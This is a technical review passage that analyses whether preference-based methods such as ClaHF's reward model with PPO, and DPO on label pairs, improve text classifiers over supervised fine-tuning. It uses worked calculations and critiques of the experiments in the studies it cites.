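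Pairs made from labels have done better with images. Bain, Rashidi and Chrastil (2026), in *Pairwise Learning Increases Data Efficiency in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell whether two pictures belonged to the same class. With 500 to 2,000 labelled pictures in ten classes, this raised accuracy by up to 5.2 per cent compared with ordinary cross-entropy training. The network started from random weights, so it had to learn everything about pictures from those few labels. A pretrained text encoder has already learned much about language, so it would probably gain less. The study also used its test set to decide when to stop training, which can make scores look better than they would be on new pictures.

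Human comparisons are more clearly useful when the goal is to place texts on a scale. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used the Bradley–Terry loss to train encoders on crowd workers' comparisons of political texts. With 2,000 comparisons, the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large produced a ranking of campaign advertisements by negativity that had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ranking. For political grandstanding in congressional hearings, the correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.66 for the best prompted language model, which was many times larger than the encoder.

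Training the same encoder to predict a numerical score for each text needed more data than training it on comparisons. But Licht and colleagues had calculated those scores from the comparisons, so this result doesn't show that comparisons are better than scores people give directly. They also didn't train a classifier.

They also found that prompted language models, given five examples, generally ranked texts at least as well by scoring each one separately as by comparing pairs. They asked the models to score each text from 1 to 9 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. P2C did not test separate GPT-3 scores, and this result makes that omission more important. A new test with a current model would need to include comparisons, scores and labels, because the model would produce better versions of all three than GPT-3.

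Developers now use language models' comparisons on a large scale, though mainly to rate texts. In *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs drawn from 200,000 web documents on qualities such as factual accuracy and clear structure. A smaller model then learned from these comparisons to score documents one at a time, and its scores matched about 92 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's choices on new pairs. The researchers used the smaller model to score 322 million documents and select training data for other language models. Like P2C, this method needs no comparisons after training, but it has no class labels for the comparisons to improve on.

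*Under the Surface* reports that models trained on language models' preferences diverge from human preferences, so a scorer can closely reproduce its judge's choices and still inherit the judge's bias toward expressive words. Garrod and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-4.1-mini, and that measurement can't detect such a problem.

Xu and colleagues raise a different objection to P2C, which is that it remains a form of supervised learning because it only adds a preference loss to SFT, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This describes P2C correctly, but it isn't evidence of a weakness. They compared ClaHF only with SFT, not with P2C, although they used the same datasets for grammatical acceptability and emotions as Kim and colleagues.

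## Does reinforcement learning on label rankings improve a classifier?

ClaHF uses a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, both of which Xu and colleagues say P2C lacks. It beat SFT on all eight datasets they tested, by averages of 0.25 to 1.54 points. But ClaHF also trains a second model on the same labels and gives the classifier more training, and either change could improve the results even if the preferences don't help.

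### From a grade to a reward

ClaHF starts with ordinary SFT and keeps a frozen copy of the resulting classifier as the reference model. A program then ranks short descriptions of the five grades by each grade's distance from the correct grade. For the review that mentions a dragging plot, the order is positive, very positive, neutral, negative, very negative.

The reward model starts from the same pretrained encoder as the classifier and has a new layer that returns a single number. It receives the review with one description at a time, so it processes each review five times. Its training combines two averages of the Bradley–Terry loss:

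reward model loss = 0.8 × average over the 4 pairs with the correct label + 0.2 × average over the 6 pairs of wrong labels

Each pair with the correct label has a weight of 0.8 / 4, or 0.2, and each pair of wrong labels has a weight of 0.2 / 6, or about 0.03. If "positive" is the correct label, ranking it above "neutral" therefore counts six times as much as ranking "neutral" above "negative".

If the reward model gives the five labels, in ranked order, scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the two averages are 0.127 and 0.207, and the loss is 0.143. Swapping the scores of "very positive" and "neutral", which is arguably right for this review, leaves the first average unchanged but raises the second to 0.374 and the loss to 0.176. Training would therefore push the scores back towards the fixed order, though only gently.

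The last stage uses PPO. With the first set of scores above and the SFT probabilities used earlier for this review, the average reward is about 1.3. PPO makes "positive" more likely because its reward of 2 is above that average, and "neutral" less likely because its reward of 0 is below it.

β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is meant to rise when the classifier has moved further than a set target and fall when it has moved less. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, is a twentieth of the rate in SFT. After training, a developer needs only the classifier, so ClaHF adds no computation when the classifier is used.

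### What the last stage aims for

For one text, write p_k for the classifier's probability of label k, q_k for the reference model's probability and r_k for the reward. The last stage aims to maximise:

sum of p_k × r_k − β × sum of p_k × log(p_k / q_k)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the probabilities that do this best:

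best p_k = q_k × exp(r_k / β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of q_k × exp(r_k / β) over all the labels, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To check the formula, take logarithms and rearrange to get r_k = β log(best p_k / q_k) + β log Z. Putting this into the aim gives:

aim = β log Z − β × KL(p, best p)

The classifier can't change the first term, and the KL divergence is zero only when p equals the best p. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model's probabilities as the prior and the rewards as evidence. The same formula appears in control theory and in physics, where it is called the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) says that researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

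For a classifier, the formula has a simple consequence. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the label's score minus a constant that is the same for every label, so:

new score of label k = SFT score of label k + reward of label k / β

For example, a reference model might give a text's two possible labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the first label's reward is higher by 1 and β is 1, then 0.6 × e is 1.63, and the first label's new probability is 1.63 / (1.63 + 0.4), or 0.80. If the reward model instead scores the second label higher by 1, that label's probability rises to 0.64 and the prediction changes. With a β of 3, it would rise only to 0.48 and the prediction would not change.

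The value of β determines how strongly the reward model affects the classifier. A very large β leaves the classifier as it was after SFT, while a β near zero gives almost all the probability to the label the reward model scores highest. Xu and colleagues don't report the values of β they used.

On a two-class task, the reward model's loss is the same as cross-entropy, so its scores are a classifier's predictions. A score gap of 1 gives a probability of σ(1), or 0.73. The first calculation above therefore combines a classifier that gives the first label 0.60 with another that gives it 0.73, and gets 0.80. Adding the scores makes sense if the two classifiers have independent evidence, but here both learned from the same labels, so some of the evidence is counted twice.

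### Do ClaHF's formulas lead there?

Korbak and colleagues distinguish the choice of a training target from how closely training approaches it. ClaHF may not get close to its target, because two of its printed formulas differ from those in the original methods.

Xu and colleagues take their penalty from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where it depends on the answer that the model draws:

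penalty for label k = β × log(p_k / q_k)

If the probability of "neutral" for the dragging plot has risen from 0.23 to 0.30 and that of "positive" has fallen from 0.64 to 0.57, drawing "neutral" incurs a penalty of 0.27β and drawing "positive" adds a bonus of 0.12β. Both effects pull the classifier back towards the reference model.

ClaHF subtracts β times the whole KL divergence from the reward, and this penalty is the same whichever label the classifier draws. For example, if "positive" has a reward of 1.5, the average reward is 1.0 and the penalty is 0.3, the penalised reward is 1.2. An accurate value network predicts 0.7, because it also learns from penalised rewards. The advantage is therefore 0.5, the same as without the penalty. Unless the code does something that the formula doesn't show, the penalty does little or nothing to limit how much the classifier changes.

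The second difference is in what clipping limits. In PPO, as introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), each update compares the new classifier with the version just before it, so clipping limits one step at a time. ClaHF's formula divides by the frozen reference model's probability, so clipping would limit the total change over the whole run. With a clipping range of 20 per cent, a wrong label with a probability of 0.6 could fall to 0.48 and lose its lead. A wrong label at 0.7 would not be pushed below 0.56, so the prediction would usually stay wrong. ClaHF would then mainly correct predictions where the wrong label was only slightly ahead.

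Xu and colleagues' text describes the ratio as between the new and old policies, so the formula may be a misprint. Either way, the best p above describes what they set out to optimise, which may differ from what their classifiers learned.

### Results on eight datasets

Xu and colleagues tested five pretrained models on each language task and four on each code task, with five random seeds for each. The language models were BERT, RoBERTa, T5, OPT and Qwen3. The table shows the average gain over SFT in percentage points, except that CoLA's gain is in Matthews correlation multiplied by 100:

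| Dataset | Task | Classes | Gain in accuracy | Gain in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | News topics | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SST-5 | Grades of film reviews | 5 | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| Emotion | Emotions in tweets | 6 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative reviews | 2 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| MRPC | Paraphrases | 2 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| CoLA | Grammatical acceptability | 2 | 1.24 | – |
| Devign | Vulnerable code | 2 | 0.85 | 1.09 |
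| BigCloneBench | Duplicated code | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The gains are small but consistent. ClaHF did better than SFT in all 38 comparisons, which covered every model on every dataset, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On average, ClaHF correctly classified about 34 more of the 2,210 sentences in SST-5 and 19 more of the 7,600 articles in AG News.

The results across datasets don't suggest that ranking the wrong labels was the main cause of the gains. Only the first three datasets have more than one wrong label to rank, and their accuracy rose by an average of 0.80 points, compared with 0.71 for the four two-class datasets scored by accuracy. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but if the method worked mostly by ranking wrong labels, the gap should be wider.

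The gain in points is largest on SST-5, whose labels have the clearest order. This is weak evidence for the rankings, because SFT gets nearly half of the SST-5 test sentences wrong, which leaves many errors to correct. ClaHF removed about 3 per cent of the errors on SST-5, compared with about 15 per cent on BigCloneBench, where it had no wrong labels to rank against each other.

### Why would two-class tasks gain?

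Since the target adds the scores of two models, ClaHF may work partly as an ensemble, a combination of several classifiers. This is an inference from the mathematics, and Xu and colleagues did not test it. The reward model has its own random starting weights and learning rate, so it will make somewhat different mistakes from the SFT classifier. It also takes the label descriptions as input. Chai, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Description Based Text Classification with Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary classifiers lack this information.

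Ensembles of text classifiers do bring gains of roughly this size. Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues (2024), in *Ensembling Finetuned Language Models for Text Classification*, fine-tuned five types of model with many different settings. They then compared the best single classifier on validation data with a combination of the best five. The table shows the share of wrong answers on test data, in per cent:

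| Dataset | Best single classifier | Best five combined |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4.62 | 4.55 |
| SST-2 | 3.96 | 3.59 |
| Film reviews from IMDB | 3.62 | 3.28 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 20.12 | 19.21 |

The gains of 0.07 and 0.37 points on the two shared datasets are smaller than ClaHF's 0.25 and 0.68, but the single classifier here was the best of about 100 candidates, which makes it harder to beat than one ordinary SFT run. A combination of five classifiers chosen at random did worse than the best single one on five of the six datasets.

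*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al.) supports the idea that the reward model helps because it is a second model, not because of its rewards. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, RLHF and direct training on the same preferences reach the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions. In practice, RLHF often does better on long texts. But when the researchers cut the task to writing two-word summaries, still a longer task than choosing one of five labels, a round of training with a reward model improved on DPO by at most about one percentage point.

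The ensemble explanation has two problems. First, PPO runs on the same texts that both models were already trained on for ten epochs with the correct labels, so they probably seldom disagree, and the reward model would have few chances to correct the classifier directly. Second, adding the models' scores raises confidence wherever they agree, which fits poorly with the lower ECE that Xu and colleagues report. Extra training at a low learning rate is at least as plausible an explanation.

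### The test of each loss

Xu and colleagues tested the parts of ClaHF only on the Emotion dataset with Qwen3. The table shows accuracy in per cent with the standard error over five seeds. The value loss trains the value network.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT | 92.57 ± 0.14 |
| ClaHF with the order of wrong labels only, no value loss | 92.53 ± 0.13 |
| ClaHF with the order of wrong labels only | 92.78 ± 0.14 |
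| ClaHF with "correct beats the rest" only | 93.15 ± 0.20 |
| ClaHF with both, no value loss | 93.20 ± 0.15 |
| ClaHF with both | 93.62 ± 0.10 |

Ranking the correct label above the others accounts for 0.58 points of the 1.05-point gain. Cross-entropy training in SFT already makes those comparisons, so a lack of preference information in SFT does not explain this part of the gain.

Adding the order of the wrong labels raises the score by another 0.47 points, or about nine of the 2,000 test tweets. The difference is about twice its standard error and is the best evidence in the paper that the order matters. But leaving out the value loss, a technical detail of PPO, lowers the score by almost as much, 0.42 points, so it has about the same effect as the order.

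The value network could be unnecessary. PPO uses one because it learns from randomly drawn labels, whose rewards vary a lot. With six emotions, a program could instead score every label for a tweet and calculate the average reward exactly. This is impossible for an essay, which has too many possible wordings.

The choice of test case also favors ClaHF. Qwen3 gained 1.05 points on Emotion, while the other four models gained between 0.38 and 0.64. Xu and colleagues mapped Qwen3's results on Emotion for many weightings of the losses, and their final settings lie in the middle of the best region. They don't say whether these maps use validation or test data. If they use test data, the 93.62 is partly a result of tuning the weightings on that data.

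More awkwardly, the test uses emotions, which have no natural order, and Xu and colleagues never define one. If an arbitrary order still helps, it may be mildly reducing overfitting rather than teaching the classifier about emotions. SST-5 would have been a much better dataset for testing the order, because its sentiment labels lie on a scale.

The meaning of "order of wrong labels only" is also unclear. In the formula, this loss never compares the correct label with anything, so training the reward model would never pair a joyful tweet with the description for joy. The text instead describes "equal constraints" on all candidates, which would include the correct one. In that case, five of the 15 pairs for each tweet would involve the correct label, and the experiment would not isolate the order of the wrong labels.

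### Which comparisons are missing?

Xu and colleagues compare ClaHF only with SFT because, they say, no mature form of RLHF exists for classification. They present ClaHF as the first systematic use of the full pipeline. That claim needs some qualification, since Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues (2025) had already adapted PPO in *GLiClass* to train classifiers that can give a text several labels, including from human feedback. Liao, Li and colleagues had also added label-based pairs to RLHF for language models in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Label-Sensitive Reward for Natural Language Understanding*.

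Even if there was no rival RLHF method, the ClaHF study should have compared its method with simpler ones such as label smoothing and P2C. Published figures can't replace that comparison. With RoBERTa on CoLA, P2C gained 1.7 points over SFT and ClaHF gained 1.5, but the two studies' SFT scores differ by 4 points, so their set-ups were not the same.

The SFT scores on SST-2 are surprisingly low. BERT scored 89.46 per cent after SFT and 90.10 with ClaHF. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the model, reports 93.5 per cent for the smaller of its two versions after three epochs of SFT, and *Syntax-BERT* (2021) reports the same figure from a separate run. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) lists 93.1 on the validation set. RoBERTa reached 93.19 with ClaHF, against 95.4 with plain SFT in *Syntax-BERT*. ClaHF's 0.6-point gain for BERT means less because ordinary SFT can apparently raise the score by 4 points.

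The other two datasets with published scores don't show this weakness. BERT's SFT accuracy on MRPC is 82.2 per cent, almost identical to the 82.1 in *Syntax-BERT*, and its CoLA score of 55.1 is above the published test scores of about 52. The problem seems specific to SST-2. It may be related to the test labels, which the dataset's makers don't fully release, as Pineda Arango and colleagues mention. Xu and colleagues don't explain where theirs came from.

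ClaHF also used far more computation than SFT. The reward model alone processes 42,720 combinations of sentence and label in each pass through SST-5, compared with 8,544 sentences for SFT, and PPO comes on top of that. A fair test would let SFT spend a similar amount. Several other controls would help to separate the possible causes:

| Control | What it would mean if the control did as well as ClaHF |
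|---|---|
| More epochs of SFT at ClaHF's lower learning rate | Extra training explains the gain |
| Two SFT classifiers with their scores added | A second model explains the gain |
| The SFT classifier's and reward model's scores added, without PPO | Reinforcement learning is unnecessary |
| A reward model trained with cross-entropy over the label descriptions | Training on pairs is unnecessary |
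| ClaHF with the wrong labels in a shuffled order | The order contains no useful knowledge |

Another useful control would be to run PPO without the reward model, giving a reward of one for the correct label and zero for the rest. It would also help to know the reward model's accuracy, which Xu and colleagues must have been able to calculate. If the reward model were already as accurate as the final classifier, PPO would only be training one classifier to copy another.

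Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only tasks with one label per text, and that errors in the original labels carry over to the reward model. The second limit weakens their case against SFT, which they say amplifies biased labels. If an annotator wrongly labels the dragging plot "negative", SFT trains the classifier on one wrong answer, while ClaHF also ranks "positive" fourth out of five and trains the reward model on that ranking. They suggest adding real human feedback, which could correct such errors because people would judge the text itself.

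## Does preference training help a language model that writes its label as text?

Developers often use DPO to train language models on preferences. If the model writes its label as text, a program can make a DPO pair from any labelled text by adding a wrong label as the rejected answer. ClaHF's improvement might come from its reward model, which acts as a second classifier. DPO has no reward model, so a second classifier can't explain any improvement from DPO.

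### The DPO loss for two labels

Write p for the new model's probability of a label and q for the reference model's, with c for the correct label and w for the wrong one:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log(p_c / p_w) − log(q_c / q_w)])

Now compare this with cross-entropy restricted to the same two labels, which depends on how likely the correct label is if the answer must be one of the two:

restricted cross-entropy = −log(p_c / (p_c + p_w)) = −log σ(log(p_c / p_w))

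DPO changes this formula by subtracting the reference model's log ratio and multiplying the result by β. If β is 1 and the reference model gives the two labels equal probabilities, the losses are identical. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for answers of any length, DPO is cross-entropy for a classifier that picks the preferred answer out of two, using β × log(p / q) as each answer's score.

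The subtraction changes which texts training concentrates on. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two labels apart at the start of training, when the new model and the reference model are still the same:

| Review | Chance of the correct label, out of the two | Push from cross-entropy | Push from DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the model finds easy | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The dragging plot | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
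| One the model gets wrong | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

Cross-entropy gives almost no weight to easy reviews, which the model already labels correctly with high confidence, and the most weight to those it gets wrong. DPO starts with a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on every pair of correct and incorrect labels and weights all pairs equally. It later gives less weight to pairs where the gap between the two labels' log-probabilities has widened since training began, whether or not the model now gets them right. That makes sense when the goal is to change a chatbot's behaviour relative to its starting point. For a classifier it looks wasteful, since widening the gap on an easy review never corrects a prediction.

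A small β also lets the model move far from the reference model. With β at 0.1, the log odds of the correct label against the wrong one must rise by 10 before the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. The odds are then about 22,000 times those in the reference model.

### Where is the minimum?

Suppose 60 per cent of readers call a sentence positive and 40 per cent call it neutral, and a program turns each reader's label into a pair. The DPO loss is lowest when:

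log(p_c / p_w) = log(q_c / q_w) + (1/β) × log(0.6 / 0.4)

If SFT has already taught the reference model the right probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, more SFT on the same labels would not change them. DPO would raise the 0.6 to 0.69 with a β of 1, and to 0.99 with a β of 0.1, because the reference model already reflects the readers' votes and DPO adds them again, with ten times the weight when β is 0.1.

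When every label for a text is the same, the last term becomes infinite and the loss has no finite minimum. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a general formula that leads to the same conclusion:

best p for an answer ∝ q × (share among preferred answers / share among rejected answers)^(1/β)

If a correct label never appears as a rejected answer, the odds that it is preferred have a zero in the denominator, so DPO never reaches its minimum. SFT on hard labels never reaches its minimum either, but it pushes the probability of the correct label toward one, whereas DPO only requires the ratio of the correct label's probability to the rejected label's to keep growing.

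### Nothing holds up the correct label

The ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's can grow while both probabilities fall. Asadi and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which fixes how the two probabilities relate but not how large they are, leaving one equation with two unknowns. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) adds that the loss can approach its lowest value if the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, almost regardless of the preferred answer's probability.

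Here are two ways in which training might change the probabilities for the dragging plot:

| | Positive | Neutral | Everything else | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| First outcome | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Second outcome | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.14 |

DPO can't distinguish the two outcomes, because "positive" is about 28 times as likely as "neutral" in both. In the second outcome, the model might well answer "very positive" or something that isn't a label at all.

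Short labels reduce this risk. If each label is a single token, log(p_c / p_w) is the difference between the two labels' scores. Training on a pair then raises the score for "positive", lowers the score for "neutral" by the same amount, and does not directly change the other scores. If each score could change independently, the probability of "positive" would always rise. It can fall only because the labels share weights, so an update that lowers the score for "neutral" can also lower the score for "positive" or raise the score for "very positive".

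Restricting the output to permitted labels rules out answers that aren't labels. With only two labels, probability can't move outside the preference pair, so one label's probability can't fall unless the other's rises. With five labels, probability can still move to a wrong label outside the pair, such as "very positive", because training on the pair does nothing to lower it, whereas SFT pushes down all four wrong labels at once.

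One remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss. Cho and colleagues point out that DPO's weight on the gradient of that answer's log-probability is at most β and shrinks during training, while SFT's weight stays constant. With the common settings of 0.1 for β and 1 for the weight on the SFT loss, SFT's contribution is at least ten times as large, so on labels the combined method is mostly SFT. Cho and colleagues prefer to set a minimum for the rejected answer's probability inside the loss, which removes the benefit of driving it to zero.

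### When DPO turns into SFT

Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO is nearly the same as SFT when the preferred answers stay fixed, the current model produces the rejected ones, and β is small. For labels, a small β keeps the sigmoid in DPO's gradient close to one half, so each pair pushes the correct label's score up by about β/2 and the rejected label's score down by the same amount.

Suppose the model samples the rejected label for the dragging plot from its own probabilities. "Positive" is always pushed up as the chosen label, but 64 per cent of the time it is also the rejected label, and the two pushes cancel. The average push on "positive" is therefore 0.36 × β/2 upwards. "Neutral" is pushed down by 0.23 × β/2 on average, and any other wrong label by its own probability times β/2. These are the SFT gradients from earlier, multiplied by β/2. The next term in the approximation is a weak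 pull back towards the reference model.

To test the theorem, Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chat data with DPO and with continued SFT. DPO scored higher on nine of ten measurements, by less than a point on eight of them. The ninth was a test of conversation quality, where DPO won 37.6 per cent of comparisons and SFT won 35.8 per cent.

Their other experiments used ordinary DPO and varied the quality of the answers. The conversation score varied only between 33.6 and 36.5 per cent across different choices of rejected answers when the preferred answers were the best available. Improving the preferred answers raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent when the rejected answers were the worst.

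DPO on labels looks unpromising because the preferred answer is always the correct label, which SFT already trains the model to produce. The developer can choose only the wrong label to pair with it. If a review says the plot drags, choosing at random trains the model equally against "very negative" and "neutral". Choosing the wrong label that the model finds most likely trains it against mistakes it might make.

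### Models that write only a label

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B with SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks. Four of the tasks need only a label. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, CommonsenseQA offers five possible answers, AG News has its four topics, and HellaSwag asks which of four sentences best continues a description. DPO's rejected answers for these tasks were random wrong labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

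| Task | Options | Before | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 2 | 84.4 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 80.2 |
| AG News | 4 | 85.6 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 79.6 | 91.3 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Average of the four | | 82.0 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 85.5 |

SFT did best on all four tasks and left the model far better calibrated. DPO almost matched it on BoolQ, which has only two answers, so a single preference pair covers the only possible comparison. On the tasks with more options, DPO fell 0.9 to 2.0 points behind. The mathematics predicts this pattern, but four tasks are too few to confirm it.

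Average accuracy over all seven tasks was 82.0 per cent for SFT, 81.3 for DPO and 80.6 for GRPO. SFT's whole lead over GRPO, and nearly all of its lead over DPO, comes from the four tasks where the model writes a label. On the other three tasks, where the model writes a free answer to questions on school maths and general knowledge, GRPO did best with an average of 74.0 per cent, compared with 73.1 for SFT and 73.0 for DPO.

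However, DPO had less training. Both methods ran for 1,600 steps, but SFT used 32 examples per step, while DPO used 16 pairs per step and half the learning rate. SFT therefore went through the data about one and a half times, while DPO saw less than three quarters of it. DPO still achieved about four fifths of SFT's improvement on the label tasks, so equal training might have closed the gap, but there is no evidence here that DPO would have overtaken SFT.

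DPO after SFT is the more common recipe, and Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025), in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*, tried it on Indian social media posts. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to decide whether a post was derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, and answer 0, 1 or 2. After SFT on 3,156 posts, they ran the model on 790 new ones and paired each correct label with the wrong label that the model found most likely. The table gives F1 scores on 987 test posts, multiplied by 100:

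| Class | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Exclusionary | 52.4 | 50.2 |
| Dangerous | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| Macro-F1 | 69.5 | 68.4 |

The fall is small enough to be due to chance. Still, DPO did not improve the score, although it used the more sensible kind of wrong label and a quarter more labelled posts than SFT. Mahajan and Rangaswamy also used the 790 posts to choose weights for averaging the probabilities of four Llama models trained with SFT. The weighted average gave a macro-F1 of 70.4.

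They attribute the result to DPO being designed for style and preferences in generated text, not for classification. That can't be the whole reason, because DPO on labels is a classification loss. The SFT model may have had little left to learn from 790 posts.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, studied a much smaller model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and it learned from 283,011 pairs of questions. Accuracy on the 40,430 development pairs, in per cent, was as follows:

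| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT | 89.87 |
| DPO from the start | 89.46 |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

Feng and Yang were surprised that DPO did so well without SFT first, and suggest that its pairs closely resemble the labels. On this task the resemblance is almost an identity. Their model has a classification head with two classes instead of writing its label, and the DPO loss they print leaves out the reference model. What remains is:

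loss = −log σ(β × (score of the correct label − score of the wrong label))

This is ordinary cross-entropy with the scores multiplied by β, which was 0.2. The model can compensate by learning scores five times as large, so the two methods should make much the same predictions.

Adding DPO after nine epochs gained 0.18 points, or about 73 pairs of questions. Feng and Yang ran each recipe once and used the same development set to tune DPO and to pick the best epoch. The DPO stage also added five epochs at a low learning rate, and they didn't try five more epochs of SFT at that rate. They treat the differences as descriptive. SFT scored 89.87 when they trained all the weights and 87.70 when they trained only a small set of added ones, a far larger difference than DPO made.

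### When the model also writes reasons

When a model writes an explanation before its label, SFT mostly trains it to copy the explanation's wording, because the loss is summed over all tokens and an explanation might have 150 tokens while the label has one. Mahajan and Rangaswamy found that SFT on labels alone worked better than SFT on explanations and labels. DPO might fix some of this problem, because any words that two answers share before they diverge cancel exactly in its loss, which leaves the parts that lead to different labels.

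*BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Gupta, Kumar and Sinha, 2026) provides the most direct test. It describes an entry in a competition to detect polarized posts, roughly those that set groups of people against each other. The model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, fills in a form before answering 0 or 1. It names the target and type of claim, checks for six warning signs such as stereotyping and dehumanization, and writes a one-sentence justification. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the forms used for supervised fine-tuning.

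To make pairs, Gupta and colleagues had larger models fill in the form several times for each training post. If some answers were right and others wrong, a right one became the preferred answer and a wrong one the rejected answer. The table shows macro-F1 on 1,452 test posts:

| Model writes | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Only a label | 0.781 | 0.699 |
| Reasons and a label | 0.771 | 0.789 |

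Gupta and colleagues conclude that the reasons are valuable because they make DPO work, but their comparison was not a fair test. Both rows used the same pairs of completed forms. The model in the first row had learned to answer with a bare 0 or 1, and DPO then trained it on pairs of long texts of a kind it never writes. This mismatch could explain the collapse. Pairs of bare labels would have made the test fair, and the other studies suggest that training on them would have had little effect.

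The gain in the second row is probably smaller than it looks, because the score of 0.771 comes from three epochs of SFT, and SFT alone reached 0.780 after ten. Gupta and colleagues report 0.789 for DPO applied to the ten-epoch model. In that fairer comparison, the number of mistakes fell from 295 to 287.

A later experiment used Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, and used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to filter the pairs. SFT with reasons now scored higher than SFT on labels alone (0.810 against 0.802), and DPO raised the score to 0.816. The DPO score is the best of nine runs with different values of β, selected by test-set score. The nine runs average 0.811, and three scored below SFT, contrary to the paper's claim that all nine beat it.

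DPO also overtrained easily in these runs. With an earlier set of 260 pairs, macro-F1 was 0.801 after two epochs and 0.651 after ten, as one might expect from a loss with no finite minimum.

### Can pairs make some mistakes count for more?

Gupta and colleagues wanted their preferences to record that some mistakes are worse than others, which hard labels can't do. They argue that a missed polarized post may spread unchecked, whereas a moderator can reverse a false alarm, so they ranked correct answers first, false alarms second and misses last.

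That ranking can't work as intended. A false alarm is possible only on a post that isn't polarized, and a miss only on one that is, so no pair of answers to the same post could rank a false alarm above a miss. Every pair ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, which is information the labels already provide.

DPO nevertheless changed the balance of mistakes considerably. On the 160 development posts, recall for polarized posts rose from 0.51 to 0.78 and precision fell from 0.83 to 0.71. In numbers of posts, misses fell from 29 to 13 and false alarms rose from 6 to 19, so only three more posts were right overall. The test set shows the same trade for two sizes of DPO dataset:

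| Training | Misses | False alarms | All mistakes | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, ten epochs | 158 | 137 | 295 | 0.780 |
| DPO with 330 pairs | 132 | 155 | 287 | 0.789 |
| DPO with 721 pairs | 64 | 274 | 338 | 0.764 |

Gupta and colleagues got the 330 pairs by removing duplicates and pairs of very unequal length from the full set of 721. They attribute the full set's lower score to noise. But macro-F1 doesn't reflect their own view of how bad each type of error is. Training on the full set instead of the 330 pairs led to 68 fewer misses and 119 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is at least 1.75 times as bad as a false alarm.

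The shift probably comes from the mix of pairs. Pairs about polarized posts favour the answer 1 and all other pairs favour 0, so the model shifts towards whichever answer more pairs favour. The Mistral-Nemo runs fit this explanation, since 62 per cent of their pairs corrected false alarms, and precision rose and recall fell in all nine runs.

Across the whole test set, Mistral-Nemo missed slightly more polarized posts after DPO than before it, but the paper illustrates DPO with a case where the model improved. After SFT, the model had missed a polarized message about a family argument over socialism. After DPO, it labeled the message correctly, although it marked four warning signs where the annotators had marked two.

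If the number of pairs sets the balance, SFT can achieve the same balance by giving some examples more weight. Gupta and colleagues tried a weight of 1.5 on polarized posts, but their scores did not improve. Changing the decision threshold requires no training. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, a calibrated classifier should flag every post whose probability of being polarized is above 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. This works less well for a model that writes reasons before its label, because those reasons may push the label's probability close to 0 or 1.

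### Pairs about the label and pairs about the reasons

Preference data for written answers can also fail to show which label is right. Suppose two answers both label the review with the dragging plot "positive", one because the leads are likeable and the other because it misreads the complaint as praise. An annotator would prefer the first for its reasoning, but both give the same label, so the preference doesn't help the model choose between labels. A reward model trained on many such pairs may learn to give high scores to good explanations, and reinforcement learning will then improve the explanations more than the labels.

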